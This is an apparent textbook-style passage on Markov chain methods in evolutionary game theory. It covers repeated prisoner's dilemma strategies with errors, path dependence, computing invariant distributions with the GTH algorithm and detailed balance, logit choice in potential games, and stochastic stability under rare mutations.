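The result also holds if only the first player makes mistakes. Half of the matrix entries are then zero, but every outcome can still be reached from every other, because CC leads to DC, DC to DD, DD to CD, and CD to CC. The columns still add up to one, so each outcome again occurs a quarter of the time.

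Win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating after CC or DD and defecting after CD or DC. Two such players always intend the same move, because both look at whether their last moves matched. Their moves match if neither errs or both do, so in any round the probability of a match is

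M = (1 − ε)² + ε².

After a match both intend to cooperate, and CC follows if neither errs. After a mismatch both intend to defect, and CC follows only if both err. The share of mutual cooperation is therefore

π(CC) = M(1 − ε)² + (1 − M)ε².

With 1% errors, M is 0.9802, and π(CC) is 0.9802 × 0.9801 + 0.0198 × 0.0001 = 0.9607, or about 96.1%. CD and DC each have probability 0.99%, and DD has probability 1.95%. A single error interrupts mutual cooperation for two rounds, the one with the error and a round of mutual defection after it. About 2% of rounds contain an error, so about 4% of rounds lack mutual cooperation.

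Baek and colleagues also discuss grim trigger, which cooperates only after CC. Suppose two grim trigger players each make errors with probability ε. They leave CC if either errs, which has probability 2ε − ε², and return to it only if both err, which has probability ε². Setting the flows into and out of CC equal gives π(CC) = ε/2.

| Strategy of both players | Closed classes without errors | Share of CC with 1% errors |
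|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC; DD; CD and DC | 25% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | 96.1% |
| Grim trigger | CC; DD | 0.5% |

Without errors, win-stay, lose-shift has only one closed class, since DD leads to CC, and CD and DC both lead to DD. Rare errors therefore change its long-run shares only a little. For the other two strategies, the errors decide how much time the pair spends in each of the former closed classes. Two grim trigger players who start by cooperating and never err would cooperate in every round. If they err 1% of the time, a forecast that ignores the errors would be wrong in nearly every round.

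### Several closed classes

If a finite chain has more than one closed class, the occupation fractions still converge, but the limit depends on which class the chain ends up in. Let the closed classes be C₁, C₂ and so on. Each has its own invariant distribution, π₁, π₂ and so on. Write hₖ(i) for the absorption probability, the chance that a chain starting in state i ends up in Cₖ. Then, with probability hₖ(i),

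share of time in x → πₖ(x) for every state x,

and the average of the limit over many histories is

Σ hₖ(i) πₖ(x), summing over the classes k.

To find the absorption probabilities, set hₖ to 1 inside Cₖ and to 0 in the other classes, and solve hₖ(i) = Σ P(i, j) hₖ(j) for the remaining states. In the nine-state chain without mistakes, let h be the chance of ending with everyone on the right. After 02, both people toss coins. Unless both choose left, the record has a majority for right and play settles there. If both choose left, which has probability ¼, the state becomes 20. From 20, only a double "right" leads back to 02, and anything else leads to everyone choosing left. So

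h(02) = ¾ + ¼ h(20) and h(20) = ¼ h(02),

which gives h(02) = 0.8 and h(20) = 0.2.

A society that starts from 02 eventually spends either all of its time on the right or none of it, so the 80% is not a share of time in any one society.

The average over many pairs can be the same with or without errors. If tit-for-tat players who never err toss coins to choose their first moves, the average share of each outcome is ¼, as it is for players who err. But every pair with errors cooperates mutually in a quarter of its rounds, while a quarter of the pairs without errors cooperate mutually in every round and the rest never do.

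Models in which people copy each other often have several closed classes. If everyone in the dormitory uses system 1 and new choices arise only through copying, nobody will ever use system 2 again. If one random student copies another in each period, regardless of payoffs, the expected number of users of system 1 stays constant. Since that number must end at 0 or 10, a dormitory that starts with three users ends with all ten on system 1 with probability 30%. Making copying depend on payoffs changes this probability, but the population still cannot leave a uniform state without occasional mutations.

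But play may take a very long time to become uniform. In *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems*, Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues (2021) study males and females who each have two mating strategies and copy successful members of their own sex. There are no mutations, so both populations eventually become uniform. Before then, the probabilities settle into a quasi-stationary distribution, which describes where play is likely to be if it has not yet become uniform. With up to 200 animals of each sex, the averages lie at the Nash equilibrium, where half of each population uses each strategy, but the simulated history circles around that point. An observer might see only mixed states, even though their long-run share of time is zero.

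### Payoffs and mistakes that change over time

If payoffs change over time in a repeating pattern, the modeller can keep the transition probabilities fixed by adding the date within the cycle to the state. Denisov and colleagues also let payoffs vary with the season, for instance. If the dormitory's payoffs followed a cycle of twelve monthly periods, the state would be the count and the month, giving 132 states. This chain has period 12, but the share of time it spends in each state still converges.

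If the slip probability changes at random, independently from one period to the next, the chain needs no extra states. Tieman and Houba (1998) let the mutation rate vary randomly in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob. They find that a model with the rate fixed at its average underestimates the time spent in the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant. In the dormitory, if all students slip with probability 0.05 in a random half of the periods and 0.15 in the other half, the average is still 0.1. The chance of leaving system 1 rises from 0.0000091 to 0.000067, while the chance of leaving system 2 only doubles, to 0.0255. The dormitory now spends 0.26% of the time in system 2 instead of 0.071%. Seven simultaneous slips happen almost only when the slip probability is 0.15, so those periods matter more for leaving system 1 than for leaving system 2. If those periods came in long runs, the state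 would have to include the current slip probability.

Mistake rates that decline over time are harder to handle, because a finite list of states cannot include a rate that never repeats. Robles (1998), in *Evolution with Changing Mutation Rates*, studies rates that decline to zero. If behavior is still ergodic, it matches the equilibrium selected under a small constant rate, but the conditions for ergodicity become more restrictive as the population grows.

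The dormitory shows why. Suppose the chance of a slip in period t is 0.1/t^a. A dormitory on system 2 needs four simultaneous slips to leave, and the chance of this falls roughly like 1/t^(4a). If a is greater than ¼, these chances have a finite sum over all periods, and some dormitories never leave. With a = ½, a dormitory that starts on system 2 has only about a 2% chance of ever leaving. If a is ¼ or less, the sum is infinite, so every dormitory on system 2 eventually leaves it, and the probability of being on system 1 tends to one.

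With a hundred students and the border still at one third, leaving system 2 takes 34 slips, so a can be at most 1/34. The slip rate can then halve only each time the elapsed time grows by a factor of about 17 billion, compared with a factor of 16 for ten students.

### Infinitely many states

If players can choose any amount of money, for example, the chain has infinitely many states. Mistakes can still give it a unique invariant distribution. Newton proves this in *Stochastic stability on general state spaces* for models in which, with positive probability, everyone errs at once and the next state doesn't depend on the current one. Replacing the infinite set of states with a fine grid can give the wrong forecast.

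In one of Newton's examples, ten people contribute to a common purpose. If at least four contribute 1 or more, everyone moves halfway from their current contribution towards 1. Otherwise, everyone halves their contribution. It can last that everyone contributes 1, or that everyone contributes 0. If everyone contributes 0, at least four people must contribute 1 or more by mistake at the same time for the group to start moving towards 1.

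If one person slips to 0.6 while everybody else contributes 1, that person's contribution then rises to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on. It never reaches 1, so the person no longer counts towards the four. Seven slips are enough to end the custom, even if they are years apart. On a grid, contributions just below 1 eventually round up to 1, so the seven slips have to come close together to end it. When errors are rare, the group therefore spends nearly all its time at 0 in the original model and nearly all of it at 1 in the grid version.

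### Path dependence

Some economists regard non-ergodic processes as a normal part of economic history. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines a path-dependent process as one that is not ergodic, so its history has a lasting effect. A Markov chain with two or more closed classes is an example. If the chain has only one closed class, David calls its behavior pre-destined, however random the individual steps are.

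*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) shows how such a process can arise in a market. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. While neither is far ahead, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once one technology's lead is large enough, every later buyer chooses it, whatever their natural preference. If A needs a lead of 10 for this and B needs a lead of 30, A wins with probability 30/(10 + 30), or 75%. An observer who knows all the preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which.

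If technologies become less attractive as they spread, Arthur's buyers switch to whichever is behind, and the market shares converge to one half each. The shares also converge to one half if popularity makes no difference. In that case, the lead fluctuates without bound, but it grows much more slowly than the number of buyers.

Mistakes would not make Arthur's market ergodic. Suppose 10% of buyers choose the technology they like less. If A is past the point of no return, its lead still rises with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. A lead three steps past that point has a one in 729 chance of ever falling back to it, and this chance shrinks as the lead grows. The market therefore ends up with a 90% share for one technology or the other, and chance decides which. The lead can still get from any value to any other, but it has infinitely many possible values, so the theorem for finite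 chains does not apply. In adaptive play, by contrast, the record has a fixed length, so a fixed number of mistakes is always enough to overturn a convention.

Arthur's examples of lock-in include the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes arranged in 1873 to stop typewriters from jamming, and the gasoline car, which gained a small lead over steam in the late 1890s. Arthur also gives an example without lock-in, in which two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

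Critics of path dependence argued that it must be rare because profit-seekers would soon fix any seriously inefficient outcome. David replied that the concept concerns the process and does not imply that the outcome is bad. For example, which side of the road a country drives on depends on history but hardly matters. David left it to empirical research to determine how much economic change is path-dependent.

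David uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered the basin of attraction of an equilibrium and can leave only if something from outside disturbs it. One of David's cases is American telephone regulation, which microwave transmission began to undermine in the 1950s. If a modeller could give such inventions a probability, they could be added to the chain as further arrows, and a finite chain might then pass the connectivity test. But an invention may also create possibilities that no earlier list of states included. *Path dependence in an evolving system* (Brenner and zu Jeddeloh, 2023) extends the mathematical framework of Arthur and David to systems that themselves evolve.

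## Computing the invariant distribution

If a chain is irreducible, any probabilities π that satisfy π P = π are the long-run shares of time it spends in each state, however the modeller found them. A computer can solve these equations directly if the chain has few states. Larger chains usually need a shortcut, and the available shortcuts depend on how the players revise their choices and how they make mistakes.

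### Solving the equations directly

For a chain with n states, π P = π is n linear equations with n unknowns. One equation is redundant, and the condition that the shares add up to one takes its place. The textbook method is Gaussian elimination, which uses one equation to remove one unknown, repeats this until one unknown is left, and then solves for the others by working backwards.

Gaussian elimination calculates the chance of leaving state i as 1 − P(i, i), which can be inaccurate if the chain hardly ever leaves i. Suppose the students in the dormitory slip with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1. The chance p of leaving the system 1 region is then about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A computer that keeps sixteen significant digits rounds 1 − p to 1, so it calculates the chance of leaving as 0. With a slip probability of 0.00001, the same happens to system 2, so the two regions become separate closed classes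 and the equations no longer have a unique solution.

Grassmann, Taksar and Heyman (1985), in *Regenerative Analysis and Steady State Distributions for Markov Chains*, avoid the subtraction by computing the chance of leaving a state as the sum of the chances of moving to each of the others. This sum contains no negative numbers, and a computer can store 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ accurately as long as it doesn't have to add it to 1.

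Their algorithm removes the states one at a time. To remove state n, let S be the sum of P(n, k) over the remaining states k, and replace each remaining entry P(i, j) with

P(i, j) + P(i, n) × P(n, j) / S.

The added term is the probability that the chain moves from i to n and then reaches j before any other remaining state. The new table is therefore the transition matrix of the chain with every period spent in n left out. Leaving out these periods doesn't change the proportions of time the chain spends in the other states relative to one another.

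When only one state is left, give it weight 1 and bring the others back in reverse order. The weight of a returning state n is

(Σ weight(i) × P(i, n)) / S,

where the sum runs over the states that are already back, and the entries and S have the values they had just before n was removed. Dividing each weight by the total gives π.

Two grim trigger players who err 1% of the time make a small example. The outcomes CD and DC have identical rows, so we can merge them into one state, "mixed":

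| Last round | CC | Mixed | DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 0.9801 | 0.0198 | 0.0001 |
| **Mixed** | 0.0001 | 0.0198 | 0.9801 |
| **DD** | 0.0001 | 0.0198 | 0.9801 |

We first remove CC, for which S is 0.0198 + 0.0001 = 0.0199. The chance of going from DD to mixed becomes 0.0198 + 0.0001 × 0.0198/0.0199 = 0.0198995, and the chance of going from mixed to DD becomes 0.9801005. Removing the mixed state leaves only DD, which gets weight 1. Working back, the mixed state gets weight 0.0198995/0.9801005 = 0.0203, and CC gets weight (0.0001 + 0.0203 × 0.0001)/0.0199 = 0.00513. Dividing by the total of 1.0254 gives 97.52% for DD, 1.98% for mixed outcomes and 0.5% for CC. The share for CC matches the ε/2 found earlier.

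The example removes the rarest state first. This order helps control rounding errors, according to Zhao (2021), in *GTH Algorithm, Censored Markov Chains, and RG-Factorization*. Zhao adds that ordinary Gaussian elimination usually becomes unstable at around 10,000 states, while this algorithm remains very stable. Bu and Zhao (2026), in *GTH Algorithm, Censored Markov Chains, and RG-Factorization in Block-Form*, credit Sheskin with an equivalent method in the same year, 1985, and describe a version that removes whole blocks of states at once.

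Removing a state changes every remaining entry, so the algorithm takes about ⅔n³ additions and multiplications for a chain with n states. For the 59,049 states of adaptive play with a ten-period record, that is about 140 trillion operations, or two to three minutes on a machine that does a trillion per second. The full table takes up 28 gigabytes.

In *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, Veller and Hayward (2015) give an example that is too large, in which two populations of 20 play a game with four strategies for each role. Each population has 1,771 possible compositions, so the chain has about 3.1 million states. The table would need about 79 terabytes, and the same machine would take eight months. In many models most entries are zero, and methods that skip the zeros can handle more states. A modeller can also estimate π from a long simulated history.

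### Chains that move one step at a time

If only one student at a time reconsiders, the number of users of system 1 changes by at most one per period. Such a chain can only get from below z users to z or more by moving from z − 1 to z, and it can only get back by moving from z to z − 1. In any history, the numbers of upward and downward crossings therefore differ by at most one. Their long-run shares must be equal:

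π(z − 1) × P(z − 1, z) = π(z) × P(z, z − 1).

If the flows between every pair of states cancel in this way, mathematicians say that the chain satisfies detailed balance and call it reversible, because its history has the same probabilities when read backwards. Sandholm multiplies the equations together to get a formula for every state:

π(z)/π(0) = the product, for j from 1 to z, of P(j − 1, j)/P(j, j − 1).

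Suppose one randomly drawn student reconsiders in each period, taking the best reply with probability 0.9 and erring with probability 0.1. The border is still between three and four users. The count can rise from j − 1 to j only if the drawn student is one of the 11 − j who use system 2, and it can fall back only if the drawn student is one of the j who use system 1. The first factor in each ratio is therefore (11 − j)/j.

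The second factor compares the chances of the two choices. Below the border, moving up takes a mistake and moving down doesn't, so the factor is r = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. Between three and four users, a move in either direction is a mistake, so the factor is 1. Above the border, it is 9. Multiplying the ratios gives the weights relative to a dormitory where nobody uses system 1:

- C(10, z) × r^z for z from 0 to 3;
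- C(10, z) × r^(7 − z) for z from 4 to 10.

Here C(10, z) is the number of ways to choose which z students use system 1.

| Users of system 1 | Weight | Share of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.048% |
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.053% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.027% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.014% |
| 5 | 3.11 | 0.15% |
| 6 | 23.3 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 120 | 5.7% |
| 8 | 405 | 19.3% |
| 9 | 810 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 729 | 34.8% |

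Periods with all ten students on system 1 are 729 times as common as periods with none on it. This is because the steps from zero to ten users contribute three factors of 1/9 and six factors of 9, whose product is 9³. Nine users are slightly more common than ten because any of the ten students can be the one not on system 1. The forecast for a region is the sum of the shares within it.

The formula takes one multiplication and one division per state, so it is quick to compute even for large populations. Sandholm uses it for 100 players who choose between hunting hare, which always gives a payoff of 2, and hunting stag, which gives 3 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. A revising player picks at random 10% of the time. The invariant distribution puts nearly all its probability on states where between 88 and 100 players hunt hare, although everyone would get a higher payoff if all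 hunted stag.

The algorithm of Grassmann and colleagues gives the same product for these chains. Removing the highest count first changes only the probability of staying at the count below, which does not appear in the weights.

With three or more strategies, a population can cycle, for example from mostly A to mostly B to mostly C and back to mostly A. The flows between two states then need not cancel. The walker who steps clockwise around a ring 80% of the time, for instance, crosses each link four times as often clockwise as counterclockwise.

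### Logit choice in games with a potential

Some games with many strategies also lead to reversible chains. These games have a potential, a single function Φ of everyone's choices. Whenever one player alone changes strategy, Φ changes by the same amount as that player's payoff.

The dormitory game has a potential Φ. If each student is equally likely to meet any of the other nine, Φ is one ninth of the total payoff over all 45 pairs, counting 2 for a pair on system 1, 1 for a pair on system 2, and 0 for a mixed pair. Φ is 5 when nobody uses system 1, falls to 3 when three or four students use it, and rises to 10 when all ten do.

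The shortcut also requires logit choice. A revising player chooses each strategy with a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β measures how closely the player follows payoffs. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows it approaches the best reply. Mistakes that reduce the payoff more are less likely. At β = 2, a student whose nine neighbours all use system 1 chooses system 2 with probability 1.8%, because doing so lowers the payoff by 2. If all nine use system 2, choosing system 1 lowers the payoff by only 1, and the probability of this mistake is 11.9%.

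Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, introduced the resulting formula to game theory. If players revise one at a time, the invariant distribution is

π(x) = exp(β Φ(x)) / Z,

where x lists every player's choice and Z is the sum of exp(β Φ(y)) over all possible lists y.

The distribution π is invariant because it satisfies detailed balance. Let x and y differ only in player i's choice. The chance of moving from x to y is the chance that player i revises, times exp(β × i's payoff in y), divided by a sum over i's strategies. The chance of moving back has the same first factor, and the same sum because the other players' choices are the same in both states. The change in i's payoff equals Φ(y) − Φ(x), so the first chance divided by the second is exp(β(Φ(y) − Φ(x))). This is also π(y)/π(x), so the probability flow from x to y equals the flow from y to x.

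The chance that player i revises drops out, so π stays the same even if some players revise ten times as often as others. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) makes this point in a footnote. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that physicists study the same chain under the name Glauber dynamics.

In the dormitory with β = 2, the list in which all ten students use system 1 has exp(2 × (10 − 5)), or about 22,000, times the weight of the list in which none do. The share of periods with a given count is proportional to the weight of one list with that count times the number of such lists. All ten students use system 1 in 82% of periods.

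Comparing the shares of two states requires only the difference in their potentials, however large the game. Finding the share of a single state is harder because Z has one term for every list of choices, and a game with a hundred players and two strategies each has more than 10^30 lists. Z matters less as β grows, because play concentrates on the lists with the highest potential. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) builds on this result.

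The formula depends on players revising one at a time. If all ten students revise at once, using logit choice with β = 2, everyone switches from system 2 to system 1 in a single period with probability 0.119¹⁰, and back with probability 0.018¹⁰. The dormitory chain is still reversible, so the ratio of these probabilities gives the ratio of the long-run shares. The state with all ten students on system 1 is then about 160 million times as common as the state with none, compared with 22,000 times when they revise one at a time.

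According to *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012), chains with simultaneous logit choice in potential games are reversible only if the game consists of two-player games between neighbours on a network, as the dormitory's does. For other games, the modeller can solve the equations instead. In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) study two players who each have two strategies and revise at the same time, so the chain has only four states. They use its invariant distribution to infer the players' payoffs from their choices, for example the choices of simulated drivers at an intersection.

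If the game has no potential, the formula can still be a good approximation when β is small. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) splits a game into a part with a potential and a part with cyclic incentives, and finds that exp(β × potential) approximates the invariant distribution with an error of order β². This holds for the ordinary potential only if all players revise equally often; otherwise, the revision rates affect the distribution at order β.

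### Trees of mistakes

A formula that holds for every irreducible chain uses the same drawing of states and arrows as the test for irreducibility. A tree for state x consists of one arrow out of every other state, chosen so that following the arrows from any starting point leads to x. The weight of a tree is the product of the transition probabilities on its arrows. If w(x) is the sum of the weights of all trees for x, then

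π(x) = w(x) / Σ w(y), summing over all states y.

In the two-region dormitory, the only tree for system 1 is the arrow from system 2 to system 1, with weight p′. The only tree for system 2 is the arrow from system 1 to system 2, with weight p. The formula gives π₁ = p′/(p + p′), as before.

To prove it in general, consider all drawings that have one arrow out of every state and a single loop, which passes through x. We can make such a drawing by taking a tree for x and adding an arrow from x to another state y, since the tree already leads from y back to x. We can also take a tree for another state y and add an arrow from y to x. Each method makes every drawing exactly once. For the tree we started from, remove the arrow that leaves x in one case and the arrow that enters x on the loop in the other. The two methods must therefore give the same total weight:

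w(x) Σ P(x, y) = Σ w(y) P(y, x), summing over all states y except x.

Adding w(x)P(x, x) to both sides gives w P = w, so w divided by its total is the invariant distribution.

The formula is rarely a practical way to calculate π. In a chain with eleven states and arrows between every pair, each state has 11⁹ (about 2.4 billion) trees. If only one student revises at a time, each state has just one tree, in which all arrows point along the line towards that state. The formula then reduces to Sandholm's product.

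Trees are most useful when mistakes are rare. Let ε be the probability of a mistake. If a move needs a minimum of c mistakes, its probability is roughly a constant times ε^c, so the weight of a tree is roughly a constant times ε raised to the total number of mistakes its arrows need. As ε goes to zero, the trees that need the fewest mistakes outweigh all the others. The states that have one of these trees keep a positive share and are called *stochastically stable*, while the share of every other state goes to zero. Sandholm traces the method to the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell and credits Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and also Young, with bringing it to evolutionary game theory.

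Kandori, Mailath and Rob illustrate the counting with six players. Suppose that strategy 1 is the best reply when at least three of the six use it, and strategy 2 is the best reply otherwise. Play moves from any other state to 0 or 6 users of strategy 1 without mistakes. A tree for 6 users therefore needs at least three mistakes, the number it takes to leave 0 users, while a tree for 0 users needs at least four, the number it takes to leave 6. Since the minimum is lower for 6 users, only the state in which everyone uses strategy 1 is stochastically stable.

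The actual shares get closer to this limit as ε shrinks. If all six players revise at once and each errs with probability ε, there are 20 ways for three players to err and 15 ways for four to err, so the share of time in the strategy 2 region is about ¾ε for small ε. It is 7.4% at ε = 0.1, 0.75% at ε = 0.01 and 0.075% at ε = 0.001. In the dormitory, where switching takes 4 mistakes in one direction and 7 in the other, the share of system 2 shrinks in proportion to ε³ instead of ε.

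With more than two resting points, we have to compare whole trees. Suppose a married couple's property can be governed by one of three norms: husband's ownership, wife's ownership, or joint ownership. Society needs two mistakes to move from husband's or wife's ownership to joint ownership, three to move back to either, and five to move directly between husband's and wife's ownership. The tree for joint ownership with the fewest mistakes needs 2 + 2 = 4. The tree for husband's ownership with the fewest mistakes goes from wife's to joint to husband's ownership and needs 2 + 3 = 5. The minimum for wife's ownership is also 5. Joint ownership is therefore the only stochastically stable norm.

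Counting mistakes identifies the stable states without computing π for any particular ε. But if the trees of two states tie for the fewest mistakes, both states keep a positive share, and the counts alone don't determine how large each share is. Sandholm also points out that definitions of stochastic stability differ. Some let the noise go to zero, some let the population grow without limit, and some do both, in which case the order of the limits can change the answer.

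### Imitation with rare mutations

If players only copy one another, a population in which everyone uses the same strategy stays uniform until someone mutates. If mutations are rare, the mutant's strategy usually dies out or takes over before the next mutation, so the population is uniform nearly all the time.

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that the modeller can then replace the full chain with one that has a single state per strategy. Its probability of moving from "everyone uses i" to "everyone uses j" is

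μ(i, j) × ρ(i, j),

where μ(i, j) is the relative rate at which users of i mutate to j, and ρ(i, j) is the fixation probability, the chance that a single user of j ends up copied by a whole population of i. The invariant distribution of this small chain is the limit of the full chain's as mutations become rare.

Like the elimination algorithm, the proof is based on watching the chain only when it is in certain states, in this case the uniform ones. The full chain spends almost all its time in these states, so the share of time spent in each is almost the same for the watched chain. To get from one uniform state to another, the chain needs a mutation followed by a takeover. A second mutation during the takeover is so unlikely that it makes no difference in the limit.

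The result reduces the problem for the two populations of 20 with four strategies each from 3.1 million states to the 16 uniform ones. Veller and Hayward extend the method to such games, where players have different roles. If a mutant arises in one population while the other is uniform, the payoff of each strategy in the mutant's population stays the same throughout the takeover, so the fixation probabilities have simple formulas from population genetics. In their model of a sender who signals to a receiver, the most informative equilibrium is the most common one.

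Fudenberg and Imhof's main example has three strategies with these payoffs for the row player:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so all three uniform states are equilibria. Players follow the Moran process, a standard model of natural selection in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and each newcomer replaces a random member of the population. The number of mutants changes by at most one at a time, which leads to a formula for the fixation probability that resembles the product formula for π:

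ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ of the products g₁/f₁ × … × gₖ/fₖ, for k from 1 to N − 1).

N is the population size, fₗ is a mutant's average payoff when there are l mutants, and gₗ is the average payoff of everyone else. For N = 10, the formula gives these chances of a takeover:

| Population uses | Mutant uses 1 | Mutant uses 2 | Mutant uses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | – | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| **Strategy 2** | 1.68% | – | 4.63% |
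| **Strategy 3** | 2.63% | 0.33% | – |

All are far below 10%, the chance for a mutant that earns exactly what the others do. With equal mutation rates, we can find the long-run shares from the tree formula, since each strategy has only three trees. The trees for strategy 1, for instance, have a total weight proportional to

ρ(2, 1)ρ(3, 1) + ρ(2, 1)ρ(3, 2) + ρ(3, 1)ρ(2, 3).

In a population of ten, the resulting shares are 71.6% for strategy 1, 6.1% for strategy 2 and 22.3% for strategy 3. In a population of 50, they are 8.2%, 0% and 91.8%. Part of the reason for the difference is that a lone user of strategy 3 in a population of strategy 1 earns only 0.1 while the others earn 1. This disadvantage has a large effect in a population of ten, but it shrinks as more players use strategy 3, and in a population of 50 there are many more steps at which strategy 3 has the advantage.

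Fudenberg and Imhof then cut the mutation rate of strategy 2's users by a factor of 100, as if those players made fewer mistakes. In the population of ten, strategy 2's share rises from 6.1% to 86.7%. This happens because every tree for strategy 1 or 3 contains exactly one arrow out of strategy 2, so its weight falls by a factor of 100, while the trees for strategy 2 contain no such arrow and keep their weights. In the population of 50, the same cut raises strategy 2's share only to 0.4%.

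Relative mutation rates matter here because a single mutation can overturn any of the three equilibria. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, which equilibrium survives as noise vanishes depends on the number of mutations needed to move between equilibria. Making one mutation a hundred times rarer than another therefore has no effect, as long as the ratio between the rates stays fixed. The reduced chain does not apply to their model. One student who switches to system 1 in a dormitory on system 2 switches back, so the fixation probabilities are all zero and the reduced chain never moves.

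But the method can work with best replies if players interact only with their neighbours. In another of Fudenberg and Imhof's examples, based on a model by Glenn Ellison, an odd number of players sit in a circle and each plays a coordination game with the two people next to them. The risk-dominant strategy is the best reply if at least one neighbour uses it. A single mutant with this strategy therefore eventually converts the whole circle, while a single mutant with the other strategy changes back without converting anyone. The small chain can move to the risk-dominant equilibrium but not away from it, so the limit distribution puts all its weight on that equilibrium.

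Fudenberg and Imhof assume that the full chain is irreducible when mutations are possible. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on “Imitation processes with small mutations”*, gives another proof that requires only that the full chain have a unique invariant distribution, so it also covers models in which the population leaves some states for good.

### How rare mutations have to be

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measure the error of the reduced chain for two strategies. At each step of their model, a random player mutates with probability μ. Otherwise, the player compares payoffs with another random player and is more likely to copy them if they earn more. The error is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and the reduced chain's shares. It equals the largest error in the reduced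 chain's share for any region.

If at least one of the strategies is a best reply to itself, μ only needs to be small compared with 1/(N ln N). A successful takeover in such games lasts on the order of N ln N steps, so a second mutation is unlikely to interrupt it at such a small μ. When players copy at random, regardless of payoffs, the error is at most about 8N(1 + ½ + … + 1/(N − 1)) times μ. With 100 players, this bound is about 4,100μ, or about 0.4% for a mutation rate of one in a million. At a rate of one in a thousand, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

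In coexistence games, where each strategy does better when it is rare, mutations have to be far rarer. A mutant's strategy spreads easily but doesn't take over, because the old strategy earns more once it becomes rare. The population stays mixed for a time that grows exponentially with its size. Wu and colleagues show that μ must be below the order of e^(−N)/√N for the reduced chain to be accurate. The actual threshold also depends on the payoffs and the strength of selection.

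Sandholm gives an example of such a game with 100 players who imitate successful strategies. In equilibrium, two thirds of them use strategy 1. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the invariant distribution concentrates on the state where everyone uses strategy 1. This state is not an equilibrium, but the population can leave it only through a mutation. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, the population is in that state only 4.6% of the time and mostly stays mixed, with about 68 players on strategy 1. At 10⁻⁷, it is in that state 82.9% of the time. Sandholm argues that when the small-mutation and large-population limits disagree, the large-population limit is usually the better guide in economics, because people's "mutations" may not be especially rare. In biology, where mutation rates can be very small, the choice is less clear.

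## Turning occupation fractions into predictions

The ergodic theorem gives the long-run share of time the chain spends in each state, but most questions about a population concern many states at once. A forecaster may want to know how often most students will use system 1, what students will earn on average, or how long a spell on system 2 will last. All of these can be computed from π and the transition matrix.

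### Adding up the states of a region

Let A be any region, such as "three or fewer users of system 1". Its long-run share is

π(A) = Σ π(x), summing over the states x in A.

This holds because the time a chain spends in A is the sum of the times it spends in A's states.

In the dormitory where one random student reconsiders per period, the shares of the eleven counts add up as follows:

| Users of system 1 | Share of revisions |
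|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0.135% |
| 4 or more | 99.86% |
| 6 or more | 99.70% |
| 8 or more | 92.9% |
| exactly 9 | 38.7% |
| exactly 10 | 34.8% |

A forecaster who takes "system 1 wins in the long run" to mean that all ten students will be using it will be wrong about two times in three. Predicting that at least eight will use it is much safer. Predicting at least four is almost always right, but that prediction also covers cases where most students use system 2.

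The regions do not have to form a Markov chain. They did when everyone in the dormitory reconsidered at once, because the chance of crossing the border was the same from every count in a region. If students reconsider one at a time, the chance depends on the count. A dormitory that has just crossed into the system 2 region must have three users of system 1, and it crosses back at the next revision with probability 7% (a 0.7 chance of drawing a student on system 2 times a 0.1 chance of a mistake). If it has been in the region for hundreds of revisions, it probably has zero or one user of system 1, and the chance is about 0.3%. So the current region isn't enough to predict the next one. The sum rule still applies because the underlying chain of counts is Markov, which is all the rule requires.

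Region shares also don't depend on how finely the modeller describes the state. Suppose the state lists which student uses which system, instead of only how many use each. The 38.7% for nine users of system 1 is then split equally among ten lists, one for each student who might be using system 2, so each has 3.87%. The list with all ten students on system 1 still has 34.8%, which makes it the most common state, whereas the most common state in the chain of counts is nine users. The share of time with at least nine students on system 1 is 73.5% in both chains.

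### Choosing the regions

Basins of attraction are a natural first choice because they correspond to the customs that would persist without mistakes. But a dormitory's basin indicates the custom it is moving toward, which may differ from the one most students currently follow. For example, when four students use system 1, most use system 2, but the next student to reconsider will probably choose system 1.

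The nine-state model of adaptive play, in which two people choose left or right after looking at the last two periods, has at least three regions that one might describe as "the convention is right":

- Everyone chose right in both periods on record. This is the convention in the strict sense, and its share is 40.4%.
- Most of the choices on record are right, so the next two people will aim for right. The share is 49.0%.
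- Both people chose right in the latest period. The share is 44.9%.

The strict definition leaves out nearly a fifth of the periods, mostly those in which one person's recent mistake is still on record. The second leaves out only the 1.9% of periods in which the record is evenly split. The third matches what a bystander can observe without knowing the record.

Some observations depend on two successive states. For example, a visitor who notices only when a student changes system is observing pairs of successive counts, and each pair (x, y) has the long-run share π(x)P(x, y). Adding these shares over all pairs in which the count changes shows that a student changes system in 18% of revisions in the long run, even though the custom itself almost never changes.

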